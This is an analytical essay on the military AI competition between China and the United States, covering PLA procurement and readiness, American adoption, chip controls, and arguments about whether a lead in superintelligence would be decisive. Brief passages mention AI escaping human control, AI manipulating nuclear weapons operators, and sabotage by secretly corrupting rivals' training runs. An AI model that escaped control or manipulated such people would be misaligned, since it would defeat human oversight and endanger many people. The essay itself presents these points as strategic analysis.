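The PLA publishes many of its procurement requests and contracts. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, drawn from more than 66,000 procurement records. AI accounted for about 1.9 per cent of the PLA's public contracts between April and November of that year. The report estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military, and found that most of the suppliers were private companies founded after 2010.

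*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The notices name 1,560 winners, of which 338 won at least two contracts. Close to three-quarters of those 338 reported no state ownership, though some surely have undisclosed state ties. State-owned firms and defence-linked institutes still took 11 of the top 15 places. The number of notices from May to December rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

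The contracts are small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 that give a price. Those total $535.5 million over two years, or about $268 million a year, which is a sixth of the annual spending that CSET estimated in 2021. The two studies used different methods, and public notices leave out secret contracts, so the figures cannot show whether Chinese spending on military AI has risen or fallen.

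A third study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 requests from PLA units in 2023 and 2024. Many of them are aimed at American strengths. Units wanted software to detect ships and submarines, to interfere with satellite signals, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. They also wanted tools for making and detecting deepfakes. Most requests had modest budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying many things quickly and expects some to fail. The Pentagon has been trying to buy this way since 2014. However, many of the PLA's requests exclude companies less than three years old, a rule that handicaps its own effort.

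Procurement requests and awards show what PLA units wanted and whom they paid. They do not show whether a product worked, reached more than one unit, was used in training, or would survive jamming. Probasco and colleagues say they have no information on how the systems perform. The records are good evidence that the PLA is experimenting widely, but they reveal little about what it could do in a war next year.

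### What has reached the units

Wang and colleagues at RAND looked for evidence of how the PLA actually uses AI in more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and the official press. They found reports of units in several regions using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, and many accounts of AI in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of AI for faster combat decisions and cooperating swarms, with no concrete applications.

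This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the PLA would have good reason to keep its best systems out of print and the team could often read only abstracts. It is also getting old. In December 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said China had spent the past year adding AI to its targeting networks "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds sees classified intelligence, but his remark is an impression and includes nothing outsiders can measure.

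PLA specialists themselves name many obstacles, including a lack of data on complex air combat and underwater conditions. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways* from the Roadblocks study, they also worry about high-end sensors, weak testing standards, and whether communications would keep working in an intense war.

The PLA's officers are another difficulty. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle to judge a situation, understand their orders, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this is partly why the PLA wants decision software so badly. That demand fits half of Work's prediction, that authoritarian governments would turn to machines because they distrust their subordinates. But the software may not help much, because an officer who cannot judge a situation will also find it hard to notice when the software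 is wrong. *PLA Daily* has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise.

### How ready the PLA is to fight

"Peace disease" is a Chinese term for what happens to soldiers who have not fought for decades. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) borrowed it for *Peace Disease*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that draws on interviews with military personnel from six places, including Taiwan and Japan, who have dealt with the PLA directly. They set out to look for weaknesses, as a counterweight to the many studies of Chinese strengths, and they found a good number:

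- a military commander and a political commissar share authority, which could slow decisions in battle
- purges have removed many senior operational commanders
- the navy is poor at finding submarines
- the services have trouble fighting together
- corruption has led to defective equipment and to false training and maintenance records

The PLA performed relatively poorly in its last major war, against Vietnam, according to the same report (cited in Ma, 2026, *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*).

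Some of these weaknesses would matter less around Taiwan than elsewhere. The PLA's lack of overseas bases, for instance, would not hamper short-range operations. Jones and colleagues also expect the PLA to struggle with targets it has not planned for in advance, but it can plan strikes on Taiwan's runways and ports years ahead because they don't move. China most needs AI for moving targets, such as mobile missile launchers and American ships, and RAND could not find that AI in use. The American advantage under water looks solid, and the experts in Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* broadly agree on it, though they disagree about much of the military balance.

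Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, went further in Foreign Affairs in 2026, arguing that China cannot conquer Taiwan and that military technology is now shifting in the defenders' favour. Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity* reports his view that modernisation has only brought China's maritime forces to the level of France's, Japan's or Britain's, and that army generals with "breathtaking ignorance" of naval warfare dominate the PLA.

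Blair's main evidence was the navy's shortage of landing craft. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, replied that these were the wrong ships to count, because the PLA has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles and practised with them repeatedly. Shugart accepts that an invasion would be extremely difficult, but argues that doubt about whether China would succeed is not the same as confidence that it would fail.

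Shugart has the stronger argument, although slow civilian ferries are the sort of target that cheap drones and missiles can hit. Scharre's alarm is compatible with both men's views, since the United States could lack an AI advantage even if China is unable to take Taiwan. If Blair is even roughly right, the sea, American submarines and Taiwan's own weapons provide most of the deterrence, so the United States needs an AI offset less urgently.

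The PLA's weaknesses help deter a war only if Xi knows about them. A force that falsifies its training records may also send its leader flattering reports, and he could order an attack that he would not order if he were better informed. He may also think the PLA can learn without fighting. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA has turned lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into training, equipment and changes to its forces.

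### Whether AI rewards better commanders

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why two forces with the same software might get very different results. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from the information at hand, as a program does when it labels a blurred shape as a tank, and they treat AI as a way to make this easier. But a commander also needs reliable data for the program, and judgment about what he wants to achieve and which mistakes he is willing to risk. When prediction gets easier, good data and good judgment become more valuable, as petrol and roads did when cars became cheap.

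Automation should therefore work best where data are plentiful and everyone agrees on the goal, as in a warehouse, and worst where data are thin and the goal is in dispute, as in judging whether a gathering fleet is an exercise or an invasion. RAND's findings on the PLA fit this well. The argument also implies that corruption does extra harm, because software that predicts breakdowns will learn the wrong lessons from invented maintenance records. Each side will also try to feed the other false data.

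Offset-X assumes that all this favours Americans, whose junior leaders have more freedom to decide. It probably does for now, because American officers have recent combat experience and no political commissar beside them. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, also thinks that centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from getting much out of its software. But Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument applies to any well-organised military, so a PLA that trained realistically and kept honest records would gain as well. The Americans also lack the right data for a war with China, because their recent wars were against insurgents and Iran, and nobody has fought a naval war between great powers since 1945. AI may enlarge the United States' existing advantage in command, but that advantage came from training and experience, and the Pentagon could lose it by neglecting them.

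### How the Americans are doing

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. He started seven flagship projects, including one for drone swarms and one for AI agents that help manage battles. He ordered the Pentagon to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release, and he wanted contracts to allow any lawful use of them.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *US AI arms race* (2026) reports that the Pentagon changed course about a month later. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation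 by two votes to one, after a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Whoever is right about the limits on Claude, the United States spent much of the year trying to exclude one of its best AI companies from military work, even though it hopes to win through such companies.

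The Pentagon does have one AI system in wide use, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which grew out of the project Work announced in 2017. It puts data from satellites, drones and radars on a single map, flags possible targets and helps staff choose a weapon for each. In exercises, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), an earlier CSET study by Probasco. In 2026 American forces used AI, including Maven, to help plan the air campaign against Iran. The public record shows nothing comparable from the PLA.

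However, Iran was a much weaker opponent than China, and faster planning did not stop Iranian missiles from destroying American aircraft on the ground. Faster planning also does not produce more weapons, so if software finds targets faster than factories can replace missiles, a force will run out of missiles sooner.

The companies that sell such software think it can be the basis of deterrence. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that AI will do for this century what nuclear weapons did for the last. Christian Brose of Anduril, which makes drones and the software that connects them, argued in *The Kill Chain* (2020) that how fast a force can find and hit a target matters more than its ships and aircraft. Software can also improve weapons the military already owns, and engineers can update it in days. Both companies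 profit if the Pentagon agrees, and in 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

They have an interest in this argument, but Ukraine's experience supports them on the value of fast updates. They are less convincing about deterrence. Chinese analysts can count American missiles and photograph American ships, but they cannot see how good the software is, and demonstrating it would help China counter it. Probasco and colleagues add that if Beijing comes to rely on AI to interpret foreign events, the United States would have to give warnings that both Chinese leaders and their AI systems could interpret correctly.

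## Whether a lead in the most advanced AI would be decisive

Palantir and Anduril sell software that improves the forces the United States already has. A more ambitious argument is that AI will soon do scientific research better than people can, and that the first country with such a system could use it to develop better technology than any rival. If so, China's missiles and factories would matter much less, because the leader would soon have weapons that made them obsolete.

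Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). It has five steps:

1. An American company builds AI that can do the work of its own researchers, some months before any Chinese company does.
2. Huge numbers of copies of that AI speed up AI research until they produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
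3. The superintelligence turns to weapons and gets through decades of research in a few years.
4. Robot factories build the results by the million.
5. China cannot catch up or protect itself in time.

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the outcome to the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could produce a gap as large as the one in Iraq. If progress accelerated fast enough, he adds, a lead of a few months might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems could disable an enemy's forces by hacking them before factories had built any new weapons.

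*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and points out that it assumes people will be able to control a superintelligence. Others who expect AI to become just as powerful think it will escape human control and no country will win.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and compares a war against it to one between humans and mice. He fears that whoever is ahead could gain a runaway advantage, since each generation of AI can help design the next. His worry that China will gain it is stronger than his hope that America will, but he wants democracies to outclass autocracies militarily.

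His later essays are more cautious. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors, and that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, while keeping export controls on China. But full self-improvement is the second step of Aschenbrenner's argument, which is supposed to make a small lead overwhelming. If the United States gives it up, its lead will depend much more on keeping chips away from China.

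### How far ahead the United States is

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the models that anyone can download and run ("open-weight" models), was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap on cyber tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Epoch's figure is probably the better guide to military value, because armed forces need to hack and to defend against hacking.

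Neither figure compares the two countries' best systems. American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, which would make the true gap wider. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Chinese laboratories are also starting to withhold their best models. Its own estimate of the gap in May was "at least several months", and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a similar one.

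The evidence for the acceleration is better. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. This supports the second step, though a doubling is far short of what Aschenbrenner has in mind, and weapons research includes many tasks that are hard to specify.

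Faster progress doesn't automatically make a lead longer. Suppose a Chinese company is three months behind an American one, and research doubles in speed once a company's models reach a certain level. The American company reaches that level first and widens the gap for three months. Then the Chinese company reaches it and speeds up too. The gap in ability is twice as large, but the Chinese company is still three months behind. The lead in time grows only if something keeps China from speeding up in the same way.

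A three-month lead might still be large if progress were fast enough. At ten times the present speed, roughly what Aschenbrenner expects for military technology, it would be worth two and a half years of ordinary research. That is about the usual gap between the two sides in the land wars Biddle studied, and far smaller than the gap in Iraq. The 18 months that Scharre hopes for would be worth 15 years at that speed, which begins to look decisive, provided the research turns into weapons.

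Aschenbrenner would also use part of the lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the acceleration to make sure the AI was under control. A three-month lead would cover only half of that delay.

### Chips and distillation

Laboratories need advanced chips to train models, to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and to run the models for users. If AI does the research, the number of researchers a country has also depends on its chips. With a tenth as many chips as the United States, China could run roughly a tenth as many copies of an equally good model. This is the best reason to think an American lead could last longer than the gap between models suggests.

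Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence for policy, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Export controls keep the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China.

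In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China's less advanced chips would be good enough. He expected electricity to be the main constraint, and China builds power stations much faster than the United States. So far chips have held China back more than electricity has, and executives at Chinese laboratories have said so.

Chinese laboratories get round part of this through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. They collect these answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies, and so obtain much of the ability without paying for the research behind it. Distillation works poorly against systems that American companies keep private, because a laboratory needs access to a model to distil it. It also doesn't provide the chips to run a million copies of the resulting model, so it narrows the gap in the quality of models more than the gap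 in the number of copies each country can run.

Chinese companies also get chips in other ways. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. It would be worse if Chinese spies copied the files that make up an American model, because the lead in quality would disappear at once. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American laboratories were too poorly guarded to prevent such theft.

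The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on China's access to advanced AI chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. On 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule on remote access, according to CNAS. Amodei compares selling chips like the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The looser controls also differ from what Aschenbrenner predicted. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

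Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if controls are tighter and there is less distillation. Scharre's figure of 18 months is in the middle of that range. Both figures are closer to hopes than to forecasts, and Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition. Even Amodei doubts that withholding chips can gain the United States more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own.

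### From a better model to a better army

In a ChinaTalk interview, *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz makes an argument about AGI similar to his theory of how innovations spread. He doubts that AGI will arrive at a single moment and bring a sudden jump in abilities. He also says that a technical breakthrough is not the same as government adoption, and worries that American companies will lead the world while the US government lags in using the technology. China might therefore put AGI to use before the United States does, even if it develops it later.

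Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND take the possibility of a "wonder weapon" more seriously, listing it first in *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The other four are broad shifts in power between countries, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and instability as countries race. But they too observe that breakthroughs have rarely produced weapons with an immediate, decisive effect, and that how well institutions adopt a technology has usually mattered more than who discovered it. They also warn that a policy aimed at one problem can make another worse. For example, racing for a wonder weapon might increase instability.

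OpenAI staff heard the same point when they interviewed national security leaders for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, told them that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Replicator's slow deliveries give an idea of how hard it is for the Pentagon to adopt new technology.

Aschenbrenner would answer that a superintelligence could design the factories as well as the weapons. It might, but someone would still have to build the first factories, find the materials and test the products, and China has far more industry to start from. Kahl therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which neither country wins outright. American companies would keep the best models and most of the computing power, while China would get ahead in putting slightly less advanced AI into machines, factories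 and infrastructure. China's lead could easily matter more in a war over Taiwan.

Hacking is the most plausible exception, since it needs no factory. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find and chain software flaws without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. A military that had such a model six months before its enemy could field the model within weeks and would have a real advantage. Horowitz doubts that this advantage would be enough to shut down an enemy's forces, because important networks are well defended and already under constant attack. The United States could also use a lead in hacking defensively, as Firefox's makers did, to repair its own systems before China had a comparable model. This may be the most dependable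 benefit of being a few months ahead.

### Sabotage

If Beijing believed that an American company was about to give Washington overwhelming power, it would have a reason to stop the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Schmidt also chairs SCSP, whose Offset-X plan calls for the United States to win with AI. The two positions are compatible, because *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for competing hard in chips and drones and objects only to a bid for sole control of superintelligence.

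Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their model Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country considering a bid for dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would hold back. The rivals could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could attack its power supply or data centres, first with malware and eventually with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors think large AI projects are vulnerable enough for this stand-off to exist already. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack and to build data centres away from cities.

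The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in several ways. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and out of sight, so a government would not know when to act. Sabotage might also fail, because a company can keep copies of its model elsewhere and resume training. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against the strategy in a 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

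Missile strikes would do more damage, but would mean attacking a nuclear power. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that an attacker would have to be almost certain that the race ended at AGI, that coming second was worthless, and that it knew what to hit and when. A government with any doubts would rather wait and try to catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

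For now, China is much more likely to turn to theft than to bombing, because theft advances China's own AI instead of only slowing America's. While the gap is three months, China has good reason to keep following. If export controls worked and the gap grew to 18 months or two years, the lead would be worth having, but China would also have more incentive for sabotage.

The race could also affect Taiwan directly, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think AI competition would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Horowitz is less worried about this cause of war. He expects politics to decide whether China attacks, and thinks a war over chip factories would be nearly unprecedented.

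### Submarines and mobile missiles

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. China puts some of its missiles on submarines and on trucks that move around, so that an enemy can never be sure of destroying them all. As long as that is true, the United States could not safely force China to surrender, even with an overwhelming lead in other weapons. Aschenbrenner therefore argues that superintelligence would defeat the nuclear deterrent too.

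The danger comes mainly from better searching. A submarine makes faint sounds and disturbs the water and the earth's magnetic field around it, but these traces are easily lost in the noise of the ocean. AI could combine weak readings from many sensors to find a pattern that no single sensor shows. On land, it could go through satellite images fast enough to follow a missile truck from its garage to its firing position. Pruet and colleagues imagine that undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030 because of AI. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines goes on its first deployment.

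Aschenbrenner adds mouse-sized drones that approach launchers undetected, and thousands of interceptors for every missile that is still launched. Amodei is less certain, but thinks AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or blind the satellites that warn of a launch, and considers the stakes too high to assume it couldn't.

But the side that is hiding can use AI too. In a report on future warfare, Burdette and his RAND colleagues expect deception to keep pace with detection. An opponent can imitate the patterns that detection software looks for. AI can help design decoys that look, sound and move like the real thing, coordinate hundreds of them, and feed false data to the sensors. Other RAND researchers call the extreme version a "fog-of-war machine", which makes everything on the battlefield untrustworthy. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political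 scientist James Fearon likewise argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

A disarming strike also has to be almost perfect. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt were independent of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 37 per cent. At 95 per cent it would be less than 1 per cent. A single breakthrough that exposed every launcher at once would change this, but the attacker could not fully test it before relying on it. Fearon and the RAND team make the stronger argument for any technology that engineers can describe today, but Amodei's point is that nobody can say the same about what a superintelligence might invent.

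China could respond to an American lead in AI without catching up, and before it was clear whether the lead was decisive. If its leaders feared losing their second-strike force, they could build more missiles, prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack, or automate the decision to launch, as the Soviet Union did in part with its "dead hand" system. All three measures would make an American first strike less attractive, but the last two would also make an accidental war more likely. In a crisis, either side might fire early because it expected the other to.

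To defend Taiwan, the United States would need to sink an invasion fleet and destroy the missiles that keep American ships away. It would not need to disarm China, but it would need some of the same tools. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so software used to find the launchers threatening American carriers would also find part of China's nuclear force, and Beijing could not know which was the target.
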